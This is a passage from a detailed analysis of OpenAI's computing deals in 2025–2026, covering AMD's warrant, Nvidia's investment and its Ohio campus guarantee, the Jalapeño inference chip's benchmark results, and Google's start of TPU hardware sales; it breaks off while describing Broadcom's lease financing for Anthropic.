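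The last column has few numbers because OpenAI is a private company and its suppliers seldom publish sales by customer. Even so, most of the capacity was clearly not running by late 2026. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that Broadcom warned that land, power and finished buildings would determine when its chips went into service, and that Huang put Nvidia's supply at only about 70% of demand.

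鲍 and 张 write that an unnamed person told The New York Times' DealBook in September that OpenAI still considered itself very short of computing power. This is a simple reason for OpenAI to approach Google too, but TPUs ordered in late 2026 would probably arrive too late to relieve the immediate shortage.

### How firm the cloud contracts are

OpenAI's signed contracts totaled $730.4 billion in November 2026, according to AIStockWire. This total counts contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for $688 billion of it. That figure equals the sum of the Oracle ($300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion) contracts in the table. OpenAI can partly cancel the remaining $42.4 billion, which it has promised to Cerebras and CoreWeave.

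More is known about Anthropic's contracts because the company had to describe them in its share sale filings. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable, including minimum-spending agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic must pay those minimums even if it doesn't use the computers, but it can end the agreements if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach.

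OpenAI may have accepted similar terms or much looser ones. If it has to pay for most of the $688 billion regardless, TPUs would mostly add to its costs. If it can reduce those contracts, TPUs could replace some of the capacity it has already ordered.

### How AMD's warrant works

AMD (2025) disclosed in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had issued OpenAI a warrant on 5 October 2025. It covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The shares are therefore almost free, but OpenAI has to earn the right to buy them:

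1. OpenAI buys Instinct GPUs from AMD, or a third party buys them on its behalf. Both kinds of purchase count.
2. When AMD has delivered the first gigawatt of its MI450 series, OpenAI qualifies for the first tranche, or instalment, of shares. It qualifies for further tranches as purchases rise to 6 gigawatts.
3. Purchases alone are not enough. According to OpenAI, AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones of its own. The last tranche requires a share price of $600, according to ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI*.
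4. Once OpenAI has met all the conditions for a tranche, those shares "vest", and it can buy them for a cent each.

For example, if a tranche contained 10 million shares and AMD's share price were $300, OpenAI would pay $100,000 for shares worth $3 billion. The full 160 million shares would cost it $1.6 million. At a share price of $600, they would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts.

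The warrant is in effect a discount on the chips, paid afterwards in shares. AMD issues new shares instead of spending cash, so its existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. AMD had 1.62 billion shares when it made the agreement, ARY News reported, so the full warrant would give OpenAI about 9% of the enlarged company.

The share-price targets offer those shareholders some protection, because they give up the last tranche only if their shares have risen to $600. The arrangement also gives OpenAI a reason to stay with AMD, because any order it moved to Google would no longer count towards the warrant.

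OpenAI had probably not earned any AMD shares by the end of September 2026, as AMD was only starting to deploy the MI455X, a chip in the MI450 series. AMD's data-centre business had record sales of $8.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), but that figure includes ordinary server processors as well as GPUs.

A gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion. Even if AMD received only a fifth of that, one gigawatt would bring it about $10 billion, more than the division's sales to all customers in the quarter. AMD is therefore very unlikely to have delivered OpenAI's first gigawatt by then.

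AMD also has to deduct the warrants' value from its revenue, because US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a price reduction. The effect of customer warrants was one of the main topics of AMD's results call in November 2026, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

### Nvidia's letter of intent and its $30 billion stake

Nvidia's arrangement worked the other way round. AMD offered OpenAI its own shares, whereas Nvidia proposed to pay cash for shares in OpenAI.

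Under the letter of intent of 22 September 2025, OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt was deployed (OpenAI, 2025). The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia was to pay $10 billion of the investment at the start, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia-OpenAI $100Bn Partnership*.

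At $50 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's $10 billion would have covered about a fifth of the cost, leaving OpenAI and its partners to find the other $40 billion. Much of the $50 billion would have gone back to Nvidia as payment for chips.

Critics worry that a supplier can inflate its own sales by funding its customers. The concern is partly valid here, since OpenAI might have bought fewer GPUs without Nvidia's money. But Nvidia would have covered only a fifth of the cost, so it couldn't have created all the demand, because someone else would have had to believe in the project enough to pay for the rest. Nvidia would also have received shares, which could gain or lose value.

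The companies never announced a contract on those terms. Nvidia said in September 2025 that the companies expected to finalise the details "in the coming weeks". On 2 December, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the partnership was still at the letter-of-intent stage (Roytburg, 2025).

In February 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was discussing a $30 billion investment in OpenAI, according to BingX's *OpenAI trims 2030 compute plan to $600B, down from $1.4T*. It then bought a stake for that amount as part of a larger funding round.

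Many accounts describe this as a reduction from $100 billion to $30 billion. That fairly compares what Nvidia invested with what it had proposed, but the two sums had different conditions. Nvidia would have invested the full $100 billion only if OpenAI had deployed all 10 gigawatts. BingX described the $30 billion as separate from the September framework, so Nvidia was probably not going to release it in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt.

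Despite the smaller investment, Huang put the hardware plan at 12 gigawatts in August 2026, up from the letter's original 10. Nvidia also supported OpenAI that summer by guaranteeing payments for a data-centre campus in Ohio.

### Why the headline figures cannot be added

Oracle doesn't make accelerators, so it has to fill its 6 gigawatts for OpenAI with another company's chips. Any Nvidia GPUs it installs count towards both Oracle's 6 gigawatts and Huang's 12, and any AMD chips may also count towards AMD's 6.

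In November 2026, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD hardware, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). TensorWave will install AMD's MI455X GPUs at several US sites that serve only OpenAI. The first capacity should be ready in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

The 457 megawatts are probably part of the 6 gigawatts in the AMD agreement rather than additional to them. TensorWave has to obtain its GPUs from AMD, and according to AMD's filing, purchases through third parties can count towards the warrant. That would leave about 5.5 gigawatts still to place.

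The companies have not disclosed whether the capacity counts towards the 6 gigawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). Statements from TensorWave and OpenAI suggest that it does. TensorWave presents the contract as roughly 8% of the AMD programme, according to Nexithon Technologies, and OpenAI's technology chief for computing, Uday Ruddarraju, described it as advancing the existing partnership with AMD, as Dina reports.

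The same problem affects sums of money. TensorWave and OpenAI have not published a price, so the amounts in this example are invented. Suppose TensorWave pays AMD $12 billion for the hardware and charges OpenAI $25 billion over six years to cover the hardware, buildings, electricity, borrowing costs and profit.

| Agreement | Capacity | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| TensorWave buys hardware from AMD | 457 megawatts | $12 billion |
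| OpenAI rents the finished capacity from TensorWave | 457 megawatts | $25 billion |
| Total if both are added | 914 megawatts | $37 billion |
| What OpenAI actually gets and pays | 457 megawatts | $25 billion |

Including TensorWave's payments to its landlords would count some of the same spending again. AIStockWire leaves $201 billion of data-centre leases out of its main total because tenants often resell the space as cloud computing. Its $730.4 billion total for OpenAI also seems to exclude the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom chip agreements, since the five cloud and server contracts account for the whole amount. That makes it a better guide to what OpenAI has promised to pay than a sum of every announcement.

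Contracts with a chipmaker and a cloud supplier sometimes cover the same machines, even though the costs are separate. 鲍 and 张 report that Oracle had $638 billion of contracted work still to deliver, of which $75 billion involved customers paying in advance or supplying their own GPUs. A customer that supplies its own GPUs pays the chipmaker for the hardware and Oracle for running it.

OpenAI's own building projects can cause the same confusion. In July 2026 it announced a $20 billion data centre in Effingham County, Georgia, the first it would design and develop itself. Georgia Power will reportedly supply the site with 3.2 gigawatts between 2028 and 2032. Some of the site's chips could come from orders OpenAI has already announced, in which case not all of the 3.2 gigawatts would be additional computing capacity.

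The latest figures for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Trainium chips add up to 30 gigawatts, and Oracle's 6 would bring the total to 36. According to Parekh, OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. The chip total probably matches that target by coincidence, because the four figures may measure power differently and not all the orders are firm. With Oracle included, the total exceeds the target even without Microsoft or Google.

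Announced capacity may also not be built on time. TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed when it announced the contract, according to Nexithon Technologies. It has to increase that capacity about thirteenfold in little more than a year to meet its schedule.

### OpenAI's spending plan and revenue

OpenAI's total spending plan has changed several times, and the published figures cover different things:

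| Date of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.4 trillion | AI infrastructure, 2025 to 2033 |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing power up to 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing power up to 2030 |
| July 2026, in a presentation prepared for a computing deal | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure during a livestream. 史 points out that the later $600 billion figure covered fewer years and a narrower kind of spending, so the cut was less drastic than it looked. The figure then rose to $750 billion because OpenAI had signed new cloud agreements and was doing more to build its own data centres, after its Stargate joint venture had made little progress. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, also notes that some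 people considered the investments too large.

The $856 billion comes from a presentation that the Financial Times described in September. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the presentation's category of computing power and infrastructure may be broader than the one OpenAI used in February. A difference in categories probably also explains the gap between the $856 billion and the $750 billion, since both figures date from July.

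Building 30 gigawatts outright would cost $1.5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt, more than either sum. OpenAI can plan to spend less by 2030 because it rents much of its capacity and will pay part of the rent later. Its eight-year contract with Amazon, for example, runs well beyond 2030.

When OpenAI rents computing capacity, its suppliers have to arrange much of the financing. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares, according to 鲍 and 张. If Oracle or another supplier can't raise enough, OpenAI may not get the capacity on time, even if it can afford the rent.

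OpenAI's revenue is growing quickly but is still small next to these plans. Its annualised revenue for September 2026 was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Annualised revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI had earlier indicated close to $70 billion for the same month, and Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, also put the gap at about $20 billion.

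Reuters' source said the difference came mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figure directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI normally leaves out sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, whereas Anthropic includes them, so the lower figure better matches OpenAI's usual accounts. Bloomberg reported a day later that OpenAI expected to reach annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*).

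Revenue for the whole of 2026 will be lower than either annualised figure, because the company was smaller at the start of the year. Stan writes that the July presentation forecast revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. Spending $856 billion over five years would average $171 billion a year, nearly five times the revenue forecast for 2026.

OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2030, according to the same presentation. That was $27 billion less than it had projected in May. The forecast depends on revenue growing by about 77% a year for four years after 2026. OpenAI grew faster than that in 2026, when its annualised revenue rose from $20 billion in January to almost $50 billion in September, but it would have to sustain 77% growth from a much larger base.

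## OpenAI's own chip and Nvidia's Ohio guarantee in summer 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, its own inference chip, which could take over some of the work OpenAI now gives to Nvidia's GPUs. Less than two months later, OpenAI extended its ties to Nvidia by announcing a 20-year lease on an Ohio campus that will run on Nvidia hardware.

### What kind of chip Jalapeño is

Jalapeño can only run finished models, while Nvidia's Rubin GPUs can also train them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). OpenAI designed Jalapeño to move as little data as possible, so programmers can keep each conversation's intermediate results close to the circuits that need them.

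The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Like a TPU, the chip multiplies with a systolic array.

OpenAI did the core design of its Jalapeño chip. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Broadcom with turning that design into a chip that a factory can make, and with the networking chips. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the boards and racks. In April 2026, Broadcom and Google extended their work on TPUs to 2031, SiliconANGLE reported. Broadcom can therefore earn money whether OpenAI uses Jalapeño or TPUs.

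According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025), Richard Ho, a former Google TPU lead, had a 40-person chip team at OpenAI in September 2025. It is unclear how many of the others came from Google. Ho's background may help explain why Jalapeño uses a systolic array, as TPUs do, but these arrays are common in AI chips, so OpenAI could have chosen one anyway.

OpenAI says the team took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives a figure of about 16 months from the first hiring. Both figures can be right if OpenAI started its count after the team had formed.

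### What the August results measured

OpenAI published the first test results for its Jalapeño chip on 25 August. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB300 on one open model, Kimi K2.5. This figure measures energy efficiency, so it does not mean that Jalapeño was 1.5 times faster.

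The test was InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. OpenAI used three models whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | Nvidia chip | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt: Jalapeño / Nvidia | Advantage | Seconds to complete a request: Jalapeño / Nvidia | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.9 times | 1.03 / 1.80 | 1.7 times |
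| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.7 times | 1.65 / 5.99 | 3.6 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.5 times | 1.56 / 5.31 | 3.4 times |

A chip reaches its best throughput with large batches and its best response time with small ones. The table therefore shows two extremes of each chip's performance, and a real service would usually run between them.

OpenAI also reported much larger advantages, up to 104 times on DeepSeek R1, when comparing the chips at the fastest speed per user that the Nvidia system could reach. At that speed the Nvidia system can do almost no batching, so its total output is tiny, while Jalapeño can still serve many users. The comparison is useful for a product that needs extremely fast answers, but much less useful for estimating the cost of ordinary chatbot traffic.

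Measuring by power also favours Jalapeño, which is rated at 700 watts against 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the Kimi results by those ratings gives about 12,700 tokens per second for one Jalapeño chip and 16,600 for one GB300, so each Nvidia chip did about 30% more work at its peak with twice the rated power. Work per watt is still a sensible measure for OpenAI, because a shortage of power limits how many chips it can run. A full cost comparison would also need each chip's price and the power the rest of the system uses.

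OpenAI chose which results to publish, but outside testing gives them some support. OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis to its laboratory to test the chip, and Shan and colleagues report that on several open models Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they could test. OpenAI says the advantage was larger on its own leading models, but gave no figures. The test results make Jalapeño a potential rival to TPUs for inference, as well as to GPUs. However, the GB200 and GB300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Jalapeño will enter service at about the same time as Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

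According to the same post, AI-written code for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on Jalapeño than code by human experts. That range compares two programs on the same chip, so it doesn't show how Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's hardware.

### How soon OpenAI can use it

OpenAI planned to begin using its Jalapeño chip by the end of 2026 but expected to have only a limited number of systems by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). In August, OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and finishing the software. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Microsoft as one of the partners whose data centres would hold the chips, and Oracle also plans to host them.

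The chip is therefore unlikely to replace much Nvidia hardware before 2027, when Broadcom plans to deliver 1.3 gigawatts. Even then it can't take over training. OpenAI wrote that it would keep making wide use of accelerators from Nvidia and other partners for both training and inference.

### Who does what in Ohio

On 17 August, OpenAI, Nvidia and the developer SB Energy announced their agreement for the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The division of roles, as Nvidia (2026) and OpenAI (2026) describe it, is as follows:

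| Part of the project | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Buildings | SB Energy builds, owns and operates the data centre |
| Lease | OpenAI rents the capacity for 20 years |
| Computing hardware | Nvidia supplies the GPUs, ordinary processors and networking |
| Credit | Nvidia guarantees part of OpenAI's obligations for the first 4.25 gigawatts |
| Power plants | SB Energy and SoftBank build at least 10 gigawatts of generation |
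| Power lines | SB Energy works with the utility AEP Ohio and invests at least $4.2 billion |

Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, OpenAI's future landlord. OpenAI and SoftBank already hold shares in the company.

OpenAI will pay rent only as SB Energy completes capacity, so SB Energy has to raise the construction money first. The financing was still undecided on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. People with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the financing would include equity, possibly from SoftBank and a stock market listing of SB Energy.

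Neither announcement explains who will pay for the GPUs. OpenAI would normally have to buy them or find a finance company to do so. The published form of Nvidia's guarantee allows for Nvidia-owned equipment on the site and lets Nvidia enter to inspect or repossess it, so Nvidia may be keeping open the option of renting hardware to OpenAI.

### Why the campus has three sizes

Reports give the size of the campus as 10, 8 or 4.25 gigawatts. The figures are compatible, because they measure different things.

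| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 gigawatts | New power generation, and the usual headline size of the whole campus |
| 8 gigawatts | Power for the computing equipment when the campus is complete |
| 4.25 gigawatts | The part of those 8 gigawatts that Nvidia has guaranteed |
| 3.75 gigawatts | The rest, which Nvidia has an option to guarantee later |
| 800 megawatts | The first capacity, due in 2028 |

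Nvidia states that the 10 gigawatts of generation will provide 8 gigawatts for information technology, or "IT-GW". The remaining 2 gigawatts presumably cover cooling, electrical losses and spare generating capacity. SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, uses both measures in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), which refers to a "10 GW data center" and to OpenAI as the customer for 8 IT-GW.

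SB Energy can supply the first 800 megawatts in 2028 largely through existing power infrastructure, but the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines. The guaranteed 4.25 gigawatts should enter service in phases between 2028 and 2030, while OpenAI expects construction of the whole campus to continue until 2032. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

None of this capacity can relieve OpenAI's shortage of computing power in autumn 2026. TPUs delivered in 2027 would arrive a year or more before the first Ohio building opens.

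### What Nvidia has guaranteed

SB Energy's lenders need confidence that someone will pay for the buildings over 20 years. OpenAI expects to spend far more cash than it earns until 2030, and it doesn't have a credit rating strong enough to reassure them. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that leading AI laboratories are growing faster than their finances can support, so Nvidia is lending its own credit to secure a site for its hardware.

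The arrangement resembles the guarantee behind a car lease, as The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* points out. Nvidia promises that the finished buildings will keep a certain minimum value even if OpenAI stops renting them. Nvidia (2026) published a form of the contract with its August quarterly filing, though it removed many of the numbers. The process has several steps:

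1. SB Energy completes one of nine phases and that phase's lease begins. The guarantee for the phase then takes effect. Nvidia therefore bears little of the risk that SB Energy never finishes a building.
2. If OpenAI becomes insolvent, or fails to pay and SB Energy intends to end the lease, SB Energy notifies Nvidia.
3. Nvidia chooses what to do. It can take over the lease itself or name another tenant, have SB Energy look for a replacement tenant, have the buildings put up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also postpone the decision for up to a year if it covers certain costs in the meantime.
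4. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference.
5. OpenAI then owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

Nvidia has not published the guaranteed value of each phase. In a hypothetical case where one phase was guaranteed at $12 billion and SB Energy sold the buildings for $9 billion after OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference. Nvidia can't owe more than $105 billion across all nine phases, and its maximum payment on each phase should fall over the 20 years.

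OpenAI has a duty to repay Nvidia, but it couldn't repay much if it became insolvent, which is the case that matters most. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI ends a lease as the lease allows or gets a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia removed the required rating from the published contract.

The main payment under Nvidia's guarantee covers the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. The Next Web describes the whole guarantee this way, but Nvidia's filing also refers to "defined portions of lease and power payments", and the guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs. The guarantee does not cover the chips, which will cost more than its $105 billion limit.

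### How large Nvidia's risk is

The guarantee could be expensive when Nvidia can least afford it. Nvidia's revenue depends partly on OpenAI, and the value of the buildings depends on demand for Nvidia's chips (Universal Asset Owners, *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas*, 2026). If demand for AI fell sharply, OpenAI might default just as Nvidia's sales shrank and other tenants became hard to find. Nvidia argues that it could pass the site to another customer because many kinds of customer use its hardware. That is plausible if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes, but much less so if the whole industry is in trouble.

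Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of hardware at the site. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75% in the quarter that ended in July 2026. At that margin, one generation would earn Nvidia about $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, more than the maximum payment under the guarantee. Nvidia could also sell later generations when OpenAI replaced the first.

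This comparison makes the deal look better than it is, however. Nvidia could probably sell many of those GPUs to other customers, since Huang said it could meet only about 70% of demand. And if OpenAI defaulted before the site was full, Nvidia would not have made all the sales.

Critics call Nvidia's guarantee circular financing, in which a supplier funds purchases of its own products. Nvidia rejects the charge, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI remains solvent, and Nvidia isn't giving it cash to buy GPUs. But the critics are right that Nvidia's credit is helping to create a place for its own products, because SB Energy's contract makes the lease conditional on the guarantee.

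### Why the guarantee shrank from $250 billion

*Nvidia weighs US$250B backstop for OpenAI's Ohio data center* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion. The guarantee would have covered the whole campus, according to The Next Web, citing The Wall Street Journal. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% after the news, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026).

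Most of the reduction came from guaranteeing less capacity. Guaranteeing $250 billion for 8 gigawatts works out to about $31 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the guarantee for 4.25 gigawatts would have been $133 billion, so the smaller first phase accounts for about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction. The other $28 billion or so reflects a lower guarantee per gigawatt, perhaps because Nvidia narrowed what it was promising.

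Nvidia has not explained why it changed the plan. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* says investor pressure is the likely reason, which fits the fall in the share price. Nvidia may also have wanted to see the first phases succeed before committing to the rest, which its option on the other 3.75 gigawatts lets it do. If it used the option at the current rate per gigawatt, its total guarantee would rise to nearly $200 billion, so it may only have postponed much of the original risk.

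### How far Nvidia's exclusive supply extends

Nvidia's exclusivity applies only to the Ohio campus, so OpenAI can still use Jalapeño, AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs elsewhere. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that the agreement closes OpenAI's largest planned campus to AMD and Broadcom. The agreement would also exclude TPUs from the campus.

It is unclear whether the restriction already covers all 8 gigawatts. The joint announcement calls Nvidia the exclusive provider at PORTS-Pike without stating a limit, and OpenAI writes that the site will host only Nvidia computing hardware. But The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Next Web, reports that Nvidia is the exclusive provider for the first half of the site.

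Nvidia's capacity figures support the narrower reading. Nvidia counts about 12 gigawatts of existing and planned OpenAI commitments. That total would grow to about 16 if it extended the Ohio arrangement beyond the first 4.25 gigawatts, an increase that roughly matches the campus's remaining 3.75. If OpenAI already had to fill the entire campus with Nvidia hardware, Nvidia could have included that capacity in the 12. The first 4.25 gigawatts are therefore reserved for Nvidia, but the other 3.75 may still be open to competitors if Nvidia doesn't use its option.

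Under the published contract, the exclusivity lasts at least 20 years from the start of each lease. Nvidia mentions "limited exceptions" without listing them. If OpenAI earned a good credit rating, the guarantee would end, but it is unclear whether the exclusivity would end too. The exclusivity clause is part of the same document as the guarantee, but the sections Nvidia removed or a separate agreement may keep the restriction in force.

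A replacement tenant might also have to use Nvidia's hardware, which would rule out a company that wanted the buildings for TPUs. The clause protects Nvidia's sales but could make the campus harder to rent out again, and so increase what Nvidia would owe after a default.

### Converting gigawatts into chips and dollars

Nvidia expects each generation of hardware in the first part of the campus to consist of about 1.5 million GPUs and to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion.

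| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 4.25 gigawatts ÷ 1.5 million GPUs | About 2.8 kilowatts per GPU |
| $150–200 billion ÷ 1.5 million GPUs | About $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU |
| $150–200 billion ÷ 4.25 gigawatts | About $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt |

The power per GPU is twice the GB300's rating of 1.4 kilowatts. It includes a share of the power for the ordinary processors, memory and network, and the GPUs on sale in 2028 may need more power than the GB300. The price per GPU likewise includes a share of the other Nvidia equipment. The dollar figures exclude land, buildings and power plants.

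These results apply to Nvidia's systems and give only a sense of scale for TPUs, which have different power needs and prices. A one-gigawatt order of Nvidia hardware would be about 350,000 GPUs, and a 20-megawatt trial would be about 7,000.

### Whether $600 billion buys 12 or 16 gigawatts

In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia gives figures of 12 and 16 gigawatts, then writes that "at these levels" the opportunity is worth roughly $600 billion through 2030. It is unclear which level the $600 billion refers to.

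At $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost about $424 billion to $565 billion, and 16 would cost about $565 billion to $753 billion. The $600 billion is within the range for 16 gigawatts and about 6% above the top of the range for 12, so 16 is the better match on cost. The schedule favors 12, because OpenAI expects to be building in Ohio until 2032 and some of the extra capacity would probably arrive after Nvidia's 2030 cut-off. Both remain possible, since the 6% gap is small.

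The choice affects any estimate based on Nvidia's total. The $600 billion comes to $50 billion per gigawatt if spread over 12 gigawatts, but $37.5 billion if spread over 16. The Ohio figures suggest that $50 billion is somewhat high for Nvidia's hardware alone. At the Ohio rate, a two-gigawatt order would cost $71 billion to $94 billion instead of $100 billion.

The text also does not support Parekh's claim that OpenAI had committed to spend the $600 billion. Nvidia calls the sum an "opportunity", and some of the 12 gigawatts are only planned. About a third of the 12 gigawatts is the guaranteed part of the Ohio campus, where OpenAI has a lease but no building yet.

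## How Google went from renting its chips to selling them

Google designed TPUs for its own use and later rented them out through its cloud. It began delivering them to customers' data centres only in the second quarter of 2026, a few months before The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs.

### From internal use to gigawatt orders

The first TPUs met Google's own needs, including voice recognition and language translation, Vahdat writes. In 2018 Google began renting them to cloud customers but kept the chips in its buildings. OpenAI was an early user, with GPT-2.

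By June 2025 Google was looking for space in other companies' data centres. Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, became one of the hosts, according to Parekh. Hosting gave Google more room and electricity, but end customers still paid for computing time, not machines.

Anthropic then placed much larger orders. In October 2025 it announced an agreement with Google Cloud to bring one gigawatt of TPU capacity online in 2026. In April 2026, Broadcom disclosed that it would supply Anthropic with roughly 3.5 gigawatts more from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Anthropic (2026) called this its most significant computing commitment to date and said that the vast majority of the capacity would be in the United States. The two agreements total about 4.5 gigawatts, more than a third of the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment that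 Huang attributed to OpenAI.

Meta was reportedly considering TPUs in November 2025, and a chart in Parekh's post includes it among Google's TPU customers. No public figures are known for the size, price or duration of its agreement, and it is unclear whether Meta rents the chips or owns them.

### The decision to sell hardware

On 29 April 2026, Sundar Pichai told investors on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Google would start delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers in their own data centers".

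Google had evidently signed some of these sales at least four weeks before the announcement. Its cloud backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, nearly doubled in the first quarter to $462 billion at the end of March. Ashkenazi, the finance chief, said that this figure now included TPU hardware sales. Most of the backlog was for ordinary cloud services, and Alphabet did not give the hardware portion.

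Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked on the call how Google would price the chips, given that it already earned good returns using them for cloud customers. Pichai didn't discuss prices. He said that trading firms with demanding AI workloads and, in certain cases, "frontier AI labs" had wanted TPUs in their own data centres. He added that larger volumes would give Google economies of scale and help it pay for the next generation of chips. Google would sell chips directly "at times", he said, but its cloud business would mostly provide infrastructure as a service. AI labs such as OpenAI were thus among the intended buyers from the start, although Google planned to be selective.

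Selling chips also changes when Google records revenue. A five-year rental contract worth $5 billion adds about $1 billion a year, whereas a $5 billion hardware sale can add the whole amount in the quarter the machines ship. Ashkenazi warned that hardware revenue would therefore fluctuate from quarter to quarter. She expected most of the revenue from the existing agreements to arrive in 2027.

The first machines reached customers' data centres between April and June. Ashkenazi confirmed this in July but did not name the customers or describe the terms, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Google still kept most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out. Pichai said sales would grow with demand, but only as far as supply and Google's own model development allowed.

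Nowak published estimates of the volumes in August, which IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes:

| Period | TPU systems sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 0.3 gigawatts | Not given |
| 2027 | 3.2 gigawatts | $84 billion |
| 2028 | 4.2 gigawatts | $108 billion |

Both yearly figures imply a price of about $26 billion per gigawatt. The steep rise in 2027 fits Ashkenazi's guidance, but the numbers are one bank's forecast, and Google has published nothing comparable. Another analyst's estimate for 2028, shown in Parekh's chart, is $138 billion, 28% more than Nowak's.

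### What a buyer receives

Buyers seem to get complete systems, which they would need for large training runs anyway. Google's executives talk about selling "TPU hardware" and "TPU systems", and Anthropic's contracts set prices per pod, a group of TPUs that Google's own links join into one machine. Anthropic blacked out the prices before publishing the contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

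Oracle's plans suggest which equipment Google supplies and which the buyer supplies. Deutscher reports that the TPUs in Oracle's data centres will exchange data through Google's interconnect and optical switches. Oracle's own network, Acceleron, will connect them to its databases and storage. A buyer with its own site would presumably have to provide the building, power, cooling and outer network, as Oracle does.

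A third company can also come between Google and the user. Broadcom, Google's partner in designing TPUs, also acts as a leasing company for Anthropic. Its financing, which took effect on 31 March 2026, works as follows:

1. Broadcom leases equipment to a subsidiary of Anthropic, which owes it a fee every quarter.
2. Anthropic can cover the fee with a note, a written promise to pay later, instead of cash. The notes can total up to $42 billion.
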